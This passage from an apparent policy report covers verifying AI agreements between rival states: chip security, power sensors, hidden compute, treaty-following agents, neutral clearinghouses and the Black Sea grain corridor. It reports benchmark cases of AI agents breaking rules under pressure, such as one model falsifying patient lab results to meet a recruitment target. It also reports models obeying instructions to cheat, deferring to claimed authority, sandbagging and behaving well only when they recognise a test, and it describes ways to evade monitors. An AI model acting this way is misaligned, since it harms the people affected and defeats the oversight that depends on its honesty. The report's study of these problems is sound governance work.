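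The software lets a side black out secret parts of its program. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google's model depended on private functions that were not on any such list, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. AVERI also had to rely on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and vouched for the enclave. AVERI had little reason to suspect Google of cheating, but B could not accept the same arrangement from A.

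### Comparing the main designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into checking the work that a state declares and making sure that it does no other work. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be enough on its own. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, either network taps or sensors that measure things like electric power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If the layers are independent, A has to defeat all of them.

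Recent tests suggest that power sensors can detect AI training, partly because the chip regularly updates the model's weights during training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 short recordings from one Nvidia chip to distinguish training from inference and other computing, with 97% accuracy on models new to the detector. The researchers then disguised training in four ways, and an improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter can reveal training hidden in work declared as inference, provided the chips train in step.

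*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so inspectors don't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. On one chip, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If A runs training while B makes that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The test model was thousands of times smaller than today's leading models, and the operator did not adapt to the detector.

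In the Oxford report's scheme, special hardware in ordinary data centres produces hashes, and the data behind them is examined at the jointly guarded facility. The report assumes that the technology will develop unfavourably and that states will want to protect very sensitive work. It concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

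In the design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) that James Petrie and colleagues published in 2025, each AI chip shares a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors it. Both sides can inspect the second processor's design and software, and they can update its rules without replacing it. The second processor can also block forbidden work, so in a crisis B might try to use it to shut down A's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such shutdown.

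*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals by how well they keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring and find hidden ones. Most of the proposed measures deal with chips that inspectors already know about. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies supply the industry. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Hidden chips are the main difficulty. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

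Once B knows of a chip, it can check where the chip is by timing its replies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among methods states could introduce soon. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request must be within 200 km of the server that sent the request. A can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's key to another machine.

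| Design | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Undeclared software on a known chip | Hashes of the software | Replacing insecure chips | On sale, but not built to resist states |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match declared jobs | Hashes, then yes or no | Gateways and a trusted facility | Designs |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as other work | Power readings | Sensors and a trusted facility | Early experiments |
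| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Anything that people know and reveal | Whatever they reveal | Little new technology | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Mutually verified data centre | False or forbidden declared work | Yes or no | Building and guarding it together | Some years away |
| FlexHEG | Forbidden work on each chip, which it can also block | An agreed answer | New hardware around every chip | Proposal |
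| Tracking chips and searching for hidden ones | Undeclared chips | Where chips are and who owns them | Monitoring factories and shipments | Promising for large sites |

Inspectors could also visit known data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most straightforward method, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that the available methods vary in maturity, and that the two countries need more research and testing to identify methods both would accept.

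### A full regime with computing limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to continue. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

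The coalition would locate existing chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Members could impose sanctions on states that refuse to take part, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues believe this would work technically if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

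A state might try to break the ban in a hidden building. The table shows how long various numbers of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, would need for a run of 10²⁴ operations. The calculation uses 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, about half the chip's maximum in a common number format. The descriptions of the larger sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What the site looks like |
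|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Cooling like that of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 231 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 4 years | Two servers |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most sites with at least 10,000 of these chips, unless someone has hidden them. In the study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips could therefore escape notice and complete a banned run in just over three weeks.

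Hidden computing can also take place at monitored sites. If B cannot account for 5% of the work in a data centre with 10,000 chips, that is the work of 500 chips, which could complete the run in 46 days. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how tightly power readings can limit hidden computing when the operator is trying to evade them.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, an amount that would take 10,000 H100s more than six years. But a limit that high would allow much more capable models. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing, so the limit would have to fall over time, and smaller hidden sites would then be enough to break it.

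### Where the checks are weak

Every design depends on hardware that one side could have altered. Most leading AI chips come from American designers and a factory in Taiwan, so China would worry about hidden features in the chips used to monitor its behaviour. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary. This is the main reason their design doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors.

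A machine's owner can also attack it physically. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated commercial enclaves from the major manufacturers, and in some cases could then forge attestation reports. Manufacturers designed these enclaves mainly to protect customers from a dishonest cloud operator or other software, not from a state that can take the machine apart. Harack thinks the enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. Attestation between A and B would therefore need tamper-resistant cases, cameras or guards from both sides.

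The cryptography may fail too. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a 128-bit strength, for example, cuts the work of breaking a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but an agreement between A and B would have to last for years while AI systems on both sides look for such flaws. If A could break the hash function, it could replace its records with false ones that have the same hash. The two sides could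 reduce this risk by using two unrelated hash functions and two signature schemes together, so that a cheat would have to break both.

Small devices are much harder to check than data centres. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. The computer that steers one of A's ships may fit in a box. Inspectors who opened it could learn about the ship's sensors and tactics, and A could change the software as soon as they left. Agents that attack networks are not much easier to check, because a finished agent may need only a few servers. Baker and colleagues' report covers only work that uses thousands of chips over several months, which includes training such an agent but not necessarily running it.

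Finally, B could know exactly which model A runs and still not know what the model will do. Scher and colleagues point out that no one can be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools A gives it, so A would have to declare those too. Rerunning recorded jobs partly avoids this problem because it examines what the agent actually did. But if the agent probed B's grid, B would only find out afterwards.

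### Choosing what to measure

Any limit on AI also needs a measure. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the company amodo, reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

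Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would forbid perplexity below a certain value.

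This would work well in a jointly guarded facility. A brings the weights, B brings a text that A has never seen, and the facility shows only whether the model is within the limit. B would not have to reconstruct how A trained the model, as it would with a limit on computing.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, A could alter a model so that it halves the probability of every real word and spreads the other half thinly over many nonsense strings. The model's perplexity would double, but it would still rank the real words in the same order and could be just as useful.

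Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make an agent much better at tasks such as breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on total computing would count that training but would not account for improvements in method. A and B could add direct tests of dangerous skills, such as attacking a simulated power grid. They would then have to watch for models that do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

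## Agents built to refuse breaches of a treaty

B would learn more from knowing which model A runs if that model had an agreed rule built into it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents of this kind. A and B would each keep their own agents, which would obey their side's orders except those that would breach an agreed treaty. Under Rule 2, A's agent would still look for intruders on A's networks but would refuse an official's order to search B's grid for weak points.

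The proposal extends an earlier one for domestic law. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argued in the *Fordham Law Review* that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their principals. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they started from the law on human agents. Someone who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable for it, which keeps employers from profiting by passing harm on to others.

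### How such an agent would work

The two sides first write the treaty in a form that software can read. It could be an ordinary treaty, or it could be much longer than diplomats are used to, because an agent can search a huge document before it acts. A and B could set separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, or add clauses that take effect only if some new technology appears. But a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions, and negotiators still have to agree on all of it.

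Each side then builds the text into its agents. It can train them on it, much as some AI companies train models to follow a written "constitution", or it can have them check the text while they work. *Treaty-Following AI* describes such a check for models that reason in words before acting:

1. Before it accepts a goal or takes a step, the agent looks for clauses that it might breach.
2. It works out the plausible readings of those clauses.
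3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as the rulings of an arbitral body, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the risk that the treaty accepts.
5. If the risk is too high, the agent refuses and looks for a lawful alternative. Otherwise it goes ahead.

A full legal analysis before every message would be slow and expensive. Agents could save it for doubtful cases, as people do when they consult lawyers, or reuse the reasoning from earlier, similar cases. For questions that the treaty's text cannot settle, human arbitrators could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents have precedents before the first incident.

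Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total number of breaches. If the treaty accepts a 5% risk of breach per action and A's agents take 1,000 actions a year that each have a 4% chance of being a breach, B should expect about 40 breaches a year. The proposal also requires agents only to refuse, so B might never learn that A gave a forbidden order.

### The henchman problem

Suppose A's agent is loyal to A but has no regard for treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such an agent a henchman. If the agent concludes that a map of B's grid would help A, it may make one without being ordered to. If B finds out about the map, it cannot tell whether A's leaders ordered it, and will probably assume that they did. A therefore has trouble making a credible promise, even one it means to keep.

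Human staff can cause the same problem, but they face more restraints. Some refuse on moral grounds or go to the press, and others fear foreign sanctions or prosecution under the next government. These restraints would have little effect on a loyal AI agent, so a built-in refusal would have to replace them.

Such a refusal would also make monitoring less intrusive. B would not have to read A's orders or follow what A's agents do each day, because the agents would refuse forbidden orders. B would still need proof that these are the agents A has deployed, which depends on the checks on chips and data centres.

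To show that delegation to machines encourages cheating, the proposal cites experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), published as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

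| How the participant instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for every possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. An official who tells an agent to "improve our position on energy security" is in much the same situation.

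In a later experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, but the machines complied far more often. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In a similar task about evading tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the instruction, worked best against cheating. When given general reminders about honesty, the three newer models still mostly complied with instructions to cheat.

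The experiments involved tiny sums and used models from 2023 and 2024. They also show only that machines cheat when asked, whereas a henchman acts without being asked.

### Tests of rule-keeping under pressure

More recent tests cover that case. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. Each job came in two versions, one that demanded that the model meet the target and one that only made clear how much depended on it. In one job, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 met the medical criteria. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others so they would qualify, without being told to.

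Across both versions, violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. Without a direct demand, GPT-5.5 broke rules in 25% of runs. The models seldom broke rules out of ignorance. When the researchers asked them to judge their own violations afterwards, seven of the eleven offenders recognised at least 82% of them as unethical. Newer models did not reliably break fewer rules. GPT-5.1 broke rules in only 6.3% of runs, a lower rate than the newer GPT-5.5.

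Even a perfect score in 40 scenarios is weak evidence on which to base a treaty, because it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8%. A and B would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases.

Agents seem especially likely to break rules when a request claims to come from someone senior. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards into 847 rules and tested whether agents followed them while completing tasks. GPT-5's compliance fell from 99.1% to 40.2% when a request claimed the authority of a senior executive. Across six models, mostly older ones, claimed authority lowered compliance by an average of 49 percentage points, more than urgency, emotional appeals or vague wording did.

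Teams of agents did worse than single agents. With both authority and urgency applied, GPT-4o scored 72.1% when it worked alone but 38.5% in a hierarchy of agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent focused on its own subtask and none kept track of the whole rule.

Simply giving an agent the legal text may not help much. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless requests that an agent could fulfil lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of trials. Adding the relevant articles to the instructions of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no difference. This casts doubt on designs that rely on checking a text at run time, although the test covered only a model's first response and did not require a legal review beforehand.

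Explicit reasoning seems to reduce breaches of humanitarian law, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *WARBENCH* when they tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. In the same tests, small models designed to run on equipment in the field had violation rates near 70%, which matters for ships that cannot count on a link to a data centre. Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, in which three older models all targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

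None of these researchers tested an agent trained to follow a treaty. Their results show how far ordinary models would have to improve, and the large differences between models suggest that training matters a lot.

### How an agent would read the treaty

International law already has rules for interpreting treaties, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Even the United States, which never ratified the convention, has described it as a statement of customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the words in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, annexes and related agreements. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still ambiguous or the result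 absurd, Article 32 allows the interpreter to use negotiating records.

According to *Treaty-Following AI*, nothing in these rules prevents a machine from interpreting a treaty to guide its own conduct. Finding reliable evidence for an interpretation is harder, because negotiating records may be scattered or closed to the public, and a party could fake evidence of practice. The pro-Russian Pravda network published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A could similarly flood the internet with documents that present scans of foreign grids as normal.

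An agent's account of its reasoning may be unreliable too. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law. The models described the correct method, but further questioning showed that they had relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations.

A and B could avoid some of these problems by writing special rules for their agents. Article 31 lets the parties give a term a special meaning. They could also restrict agents to an authenticated archive of documents, or tell them to apply a clause as other treaty-following agents have.

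Even honest readers of a treaty can disagree about what it requires. For example, road traffic treaties require a vehicle to have a driver, and *New Technologies and Old Treaties* describes competing interpretations of that requirement, which countries now have to apply to automated cars. A's and B's agents have a further reason to differ, because each works for one side. A government's lawyer often looks for a defensible reading that favours the government, rather than for the best reading, as a neutral judge would. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will want agents that lean towards their own interests, and suggests that the parties might overlook small differences.

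For Rule 2, a small difference in interpretation could matter. If A's agents read a clause as allowing a scan and B's read it as forbidding one, A learns about B's grid while B learns nothing about A's. B also sees a breach where A's agents saw none. Before the treaty takes effect, the two sides could give both sides' agents the same few thousand invented cases and negotiate over every disagreement. For later cases, they could agree to follow the stricter reading until arbitrators rule.

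### What counts as probing

Rule 2 bans sending anything to the other side's grid controls in order to learn about them, which is less clear than it seems when an agent has to apply it.

| What A's agent does | Likely reading of Rule 2 |
|---|---|
| Sends test messages to a controller in B's grid to identify its software | Breach |
| Asks B's electricity market for tomorrow's price | Allowed, because a market server does not control the grid |
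| Scans the whole internet for a new flaw, including B's controllers | Breach on the wording, although A was not looking for B's grid |
| Studies messages from B's grid that pass through A's own cables | Allowed on the wording, but doubtful given the purpose |
| Pays a foreign firm to scan B's grid | Disputed |

Listening to passing messages is not "sending" in the ordinary sense. But if the purpose stated in the preamble is to prevent preparations for an attack on either grid, a reading that permits eavesdropping partly defeats that purpose. Interpreters prefer a reading that makes a treaty effective, if the wording allows it. A's agent could reasonably conclude that "sending" cannot be read to cover eavesdropping.

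In the case of the foreign firm, A could argue that its agent sent nothing to the grid. B would answer that a ban on probing implies a ban on paying someone else to probe. Miles argues in *Implied Terms in Treaties* that interpreters can find implied terms in exceptional cases, but only by interpreting the express terms under Articles 31 and 32. B's argument is plausible on that basis, but an agent that works for A may not accept it.

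The phrase "in order to learn" is also difficult to apply because it depends on purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that human-centred legal concepts such as intent do not carry over straightforwardly to AI systems. A's agent could scan a controller and record that it was only testing a connection.

A rule for machines could forbid agents, whatever their purpose, to send anything to the addresses on an agreed list or to obtain information about the systems at those addresses from anyone else. The ban on sending would need almost no legal judgement, and a simple filter could enforce it. But B would have to give A a list of addresses for its grid's controls, and that list would help an attacker.

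### Who answers for what the agent does

If A's agent breaks Rule 2 anyway, B will want to hold A responsible. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as stating customary law. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its armed forces, of bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct that it adopts as its own. In principle, the state is responsible whether or not it intended the breach.

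Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover software. According to the Commission's commentary, an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* argues that people usually deploy, configure and instruct an agent, and that this may be enough human involvement. It opposes making agents legal persons under international law, since that could blur the state's responsibility. It prefers to treat them as entities that depend completely on the state or are under its effective control, because the state supplies their computing power and can switch them off.

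The choice of legal route matters most for a henchman. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they disobey instructions. It is generally responsible for actors that are not organs and have no governmental authority only if it instructed, directed or controlled their conduct, and A could deny all three. A might then be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. A and B could close this gap with a clause that makes each side responsible for every AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control. Naming the agents in the clause would also remove a loophole that an agent might find, which is that treaties bind states and it is not a state.

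B would still have to show whose agent it was. *How to Count AIs* points out that holding anyone accountable first requires identifying which AI caused the harm, and that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. If a probe comes from a rented server in a third country, B can't use the clause until it can connect that server to A.

### Second agents, retraining and loopholes

The most serious objection is that A could show B its treaty-following agents while running an unbound one elsewhere, perhaps through a private company that it can disown. *Treaty-Following AI* answers that large data centres are hard to hide and that a treaty could make each state responsible for all agents operating from its territory. It also calls for better ways to trace an agent's actions to a state. This answer is reasonable for large operations but weak for Rule 2, because a single agent on a few hidden servers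 could map B's grid. The treaty would then mainly prevent breaches by A's declared agents, including breaches that A never wanted.

A could also retrain a bound agent after B has examined it. To detect this, inspectors could compare the running model's weights with those of the approved version. Agents might also have to connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgements or supplies the treaty's limits directly. Both measures have to keep working as developers replace their models, which they do often. Each new version would need approval, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that giving the old agents enough power to bind their successors could be dangerous.

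A can also free its agents lawfully, by withdrawing from the treaty. The proposal does not specify the terms of withdrawal. If withdrawal took effect at once, A would be bound only for as long as it wished. A six-month notice period would at least give B time to strengthen its defences.

Loopholes are a problem for any treaty, but a capable agent can search for them much faster than a lawyer. The proposed defences are a clear statement of purpose, a detailed text that the parties have tested against likely tricks, and arbitrators who can close gaps later. These should work against simple evasions, but they help less if A divides a forbidden task among many agents, each of which sees only a harmless part and concludes that its share is legal. An agent may also become so good at legal argument that human reviewers cannot spot a false justification.

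Finally, an agent might follow the treaty only when it recognises a test. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that current training methods cannot rule this out and that today's agents are probably too unreliable for the scheme. The scheme is meant for the more capable agents its authors expect in the near to medium term, but those agents may also be better at recognising tests.

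## Neutral checkpoints between the two sides' agents

An agent that refuses to break a treaty is only as reliable as its training. A and B could instead route their agents' actions through a neutral checkpoint that allows an action only if agreed conditions hold. Banks call this kind of intermediary a clearinghouse. The checkpoint does not need information about the agents' goals, but both sides have to trust it, so they may first consider whether they could do without one.

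### Why two parties cannot swap safely on their own

Suppose A and B want to enforce Rule 2 with filters that block traffic to the other side's grid controls. Each side then needs the other's list of addresses, which is sensitive. Whichever side sends its list first, the other can keep it and send nothing in return.

Sending the lists in small pieces does not solve the problem. In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved that no deterministic procedure lets two parties sign a contract fairly without a third party that both trust. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner extended the result to exchange in general in 1999. Before the first message, neither side can obtain the other's list, and after the last one both can. Each message adds only to what its recipient knows, so the first message that lets a side obtain the other's list does so for that side only, and that side can then stop. Garbinato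 and Rickebusch (2010) proved a version for networks with predictable timing, so better communications would not help.

Two parties can exchange lists almost fairly by sending them encrypted and then taking turns revealing their keys one bit at a time. A side that stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other needs about twice as much computing to guess the rest. But this assumes both sides have similar computing power. If side A has 1,000 times as much as side B, A can stop when it could guess the remaining bits in an hour, while B would need at least six weeks.

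A trusted third party makes the exchange easy. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities at the same time. Each sends a digital identity card to the third party, which forwards the cards once it has both. If A and B did this with their lists, the third party would hold both lists and be an obvious target.

In the late 1990s N. Asokan and colleagues designed protocols in which the third party acts only when something goes wrong. A typical one works like this:

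1. A encrypts its list so that only the third party can decrypt it, and sends it to B with a proof that the contents match an agreed description.
2. B checks the proof and sends its own list to A.
3. A sends its list to B in readable form.
4. If A does not, B sends the third party A's encrypted list and its own list. The third party decrypts A's list for B and forwards B's list to A.

If both sides are honest, they can complete the exchange without contacting the third party. But *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, proves that in any such protocol that is fair and spares both sides from waiting indefinitely, a side that holds off calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. After step 1, for instance, B can see how a crisis develops while A waits, then choose whether to complete the exchange or let it lapse.

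### A mediator that acts for both sides

A and B also make choices that they cannot hand over like a list, such as whether to keep Rule 2. For these choices, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed a mediator, a reliable party that follows rules fixed in advance and acts for players who ask it to. The mediator cannot force anyone to use it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Rule 2, the mediator needs only two rules: it cooperates for both sides if both sign up, and defects for the one that signs up if only one does. When B signs up, A gets 3 by signing up too, 1 by staying out and defecting, and 0 by staying out and cooperating. When B stays out, signing up has the same effect for A as defecting, which is A's best reply. Signing up is therefore never worse than staying out, and if both sides do it, each gets 3, as with the flexible lawyers in the divorce example. Here, though, one neutral party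 acts for both sides, so neither has to recognise what kind of device the other has chosen.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in groups. In an ordinary equilibrium no player gains by changing course alone, but several players might gain by doing so together. Suppose that A, B and a third coalition C each play this game against both of the others, and that the mediator defects against a side that stays out alone but has no rule for two sides that stay out together, so it keeps cooperating. If everyone cooperates, each side gets 3 + 3 = 6. A side that stays out alone gets 1 + 1 = 2. But if A and B stay out together, they can cooperate with each other and defect against C, and each gets 3 + 5 = 8.

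A strong mediated equilibrium rules this out, because no group can change course in a way that benefits all its members. In this example, the mediator only needs to defect against every side that stays out, however many there are. If A and B left, they would then get 3 + 1 = 4 each. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can achieve this stability in a broad class of settings.

The model assumes that a player who signs up actually gives up control of the move. A ship has one rudder, so A can hand over control of it. But A can probe B's grid from any computer it owns, so it could sign up with one agent while probing with another.

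### Both halves of a currency trade

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks for dollars it was due to pay in New York later that day, and the dollars did not arrive. Bankers still call this danger Herstatt risk.

Since 2002 a clearinghouse called CLS has protected banks in a large share of currency trades from paying without being paid. Both banks report a trade to CLS, which checks that the reports match. On settlement day, the banks pay what they owe into accounts that CLS holds at central banks. If both banks have enough cover, CLS then enters both halves of the trade in its books in a single step. Otherwise neither half goes through, and each bank keeps the currency it was going to sell.

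CLS can guarantee this because both halves of the trade are entries in accounts it controls. The US Federal Reserve supervises CLS's bank in New York, so a rival of the United States might not accept CLS as neutral.

### Grain ships in Istanbul

The closest precedent for a checkpoint in the strait involved real ships and two countries at war. Russia's invasion in February 2022 stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. On 22 July Ukraine signed an agreement with Türkiye and the UN to restart grain exports, and Russia signed separately with the same two, according to Euromaidan Press' *Agreement to export Ukrainian grain, unblock ports signed in Istanbul* (2022). The text, the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, set up a Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul with delegations from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and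 the UN. A voyage went as follows:

1. The ship applied through the Ukrainian port authorities, and the centre registered it.
2. Near the Turkish straits, a team with members from all four delegations searched the ship for unauthorised cargo and people.
3. The delegations told their armed forces about the voyage. If the forces had no objection, the delegations confirmed that the ship could move safely, as the Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* required.
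4. The ship sailed through an agreed corridor, which the parties monitored remotely. Warships, military aircraft and drones had to keep their distance.
5. On the way back, a joint team searched the ship again.

Both countries had inspectors on the same deck, so neither had to rely on the other's. Over the year, 730 ships made 1,004 trips and carried 32.9 million tonnes of food, according to the United Nations' final figures (2023).

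On 30 October 2022 the Russian delegation announced that it was suspending its part in the centre's work, including inspections, but the other three delegations continued (United Nations, 2022). RFE/RL's *Three More Grain Ships Leave Ukrainian Ports Under Deal, Despite Russian Suspension* reports that three ships had left by midday on 1 November, with Russia only informed. UN and Turkish inspectors completed 36 inspections that day. The United Nations (2022) called this arrangement a "temporary and extraordinary measure" and planned no sailings for 2 November, the day Russia returned.

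A slower method worked better. Every party had to agree on the pace of inspections, as UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) explains, so any of them could hold up traffic by doing less. In early December 91 ships were waiting, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *Inspection challenges at Black Sea Grain Corridor*. Figures from the United Nations (2023) show what happened next:

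| Month in 2023 | Completed inspections per day | Food exported (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| February | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| March | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| April | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| May | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| June | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| July (to the 14th) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The average inspection time also rose from 2 hours 12 minutes in February to 4 hours 12 minutes in July. The parties approved no new ships after 27 June.

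The agreement ran for 120 days at a time and renewed automatically unless a party objected. In March and again in May, Russia agreed to only 60 more days. On 17 July it ended the deal and withdrew its security guarantees. Russia said the other side had not met its demands for easier Russian exports, according to Lloyd's List's *Russian termination of Ukraine grain deal promises pain for millions, says UN*.

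Whether or not that complaint was sincere, it points to a flaw in the design. The centre handled only Ukrainian exports. A separate memorandum with the UN covered what Russia expected in return, but the UN did not control the banks and insurers that Russian exporters needed. CLS settles both halves of a trade or neither, but in Istanbul the ships sailed whether or not Russia got its half, and Russia's remedy was to stop them. A and B could tie the two halves together by clearing one ship from each side at a time. They could also treat a ship as cleared if a delegation's inspectors fail to turn up. That would prevent either side from quietly slowing inspections, but a side that can fire on the ships could still end the arrangement openly.

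### A proof with every action

AI agents take far too many actions for joint inspection teams to approve each one. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) have a program approve them instead. They build on an idea George Necula published in 1997, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The untrusted party has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

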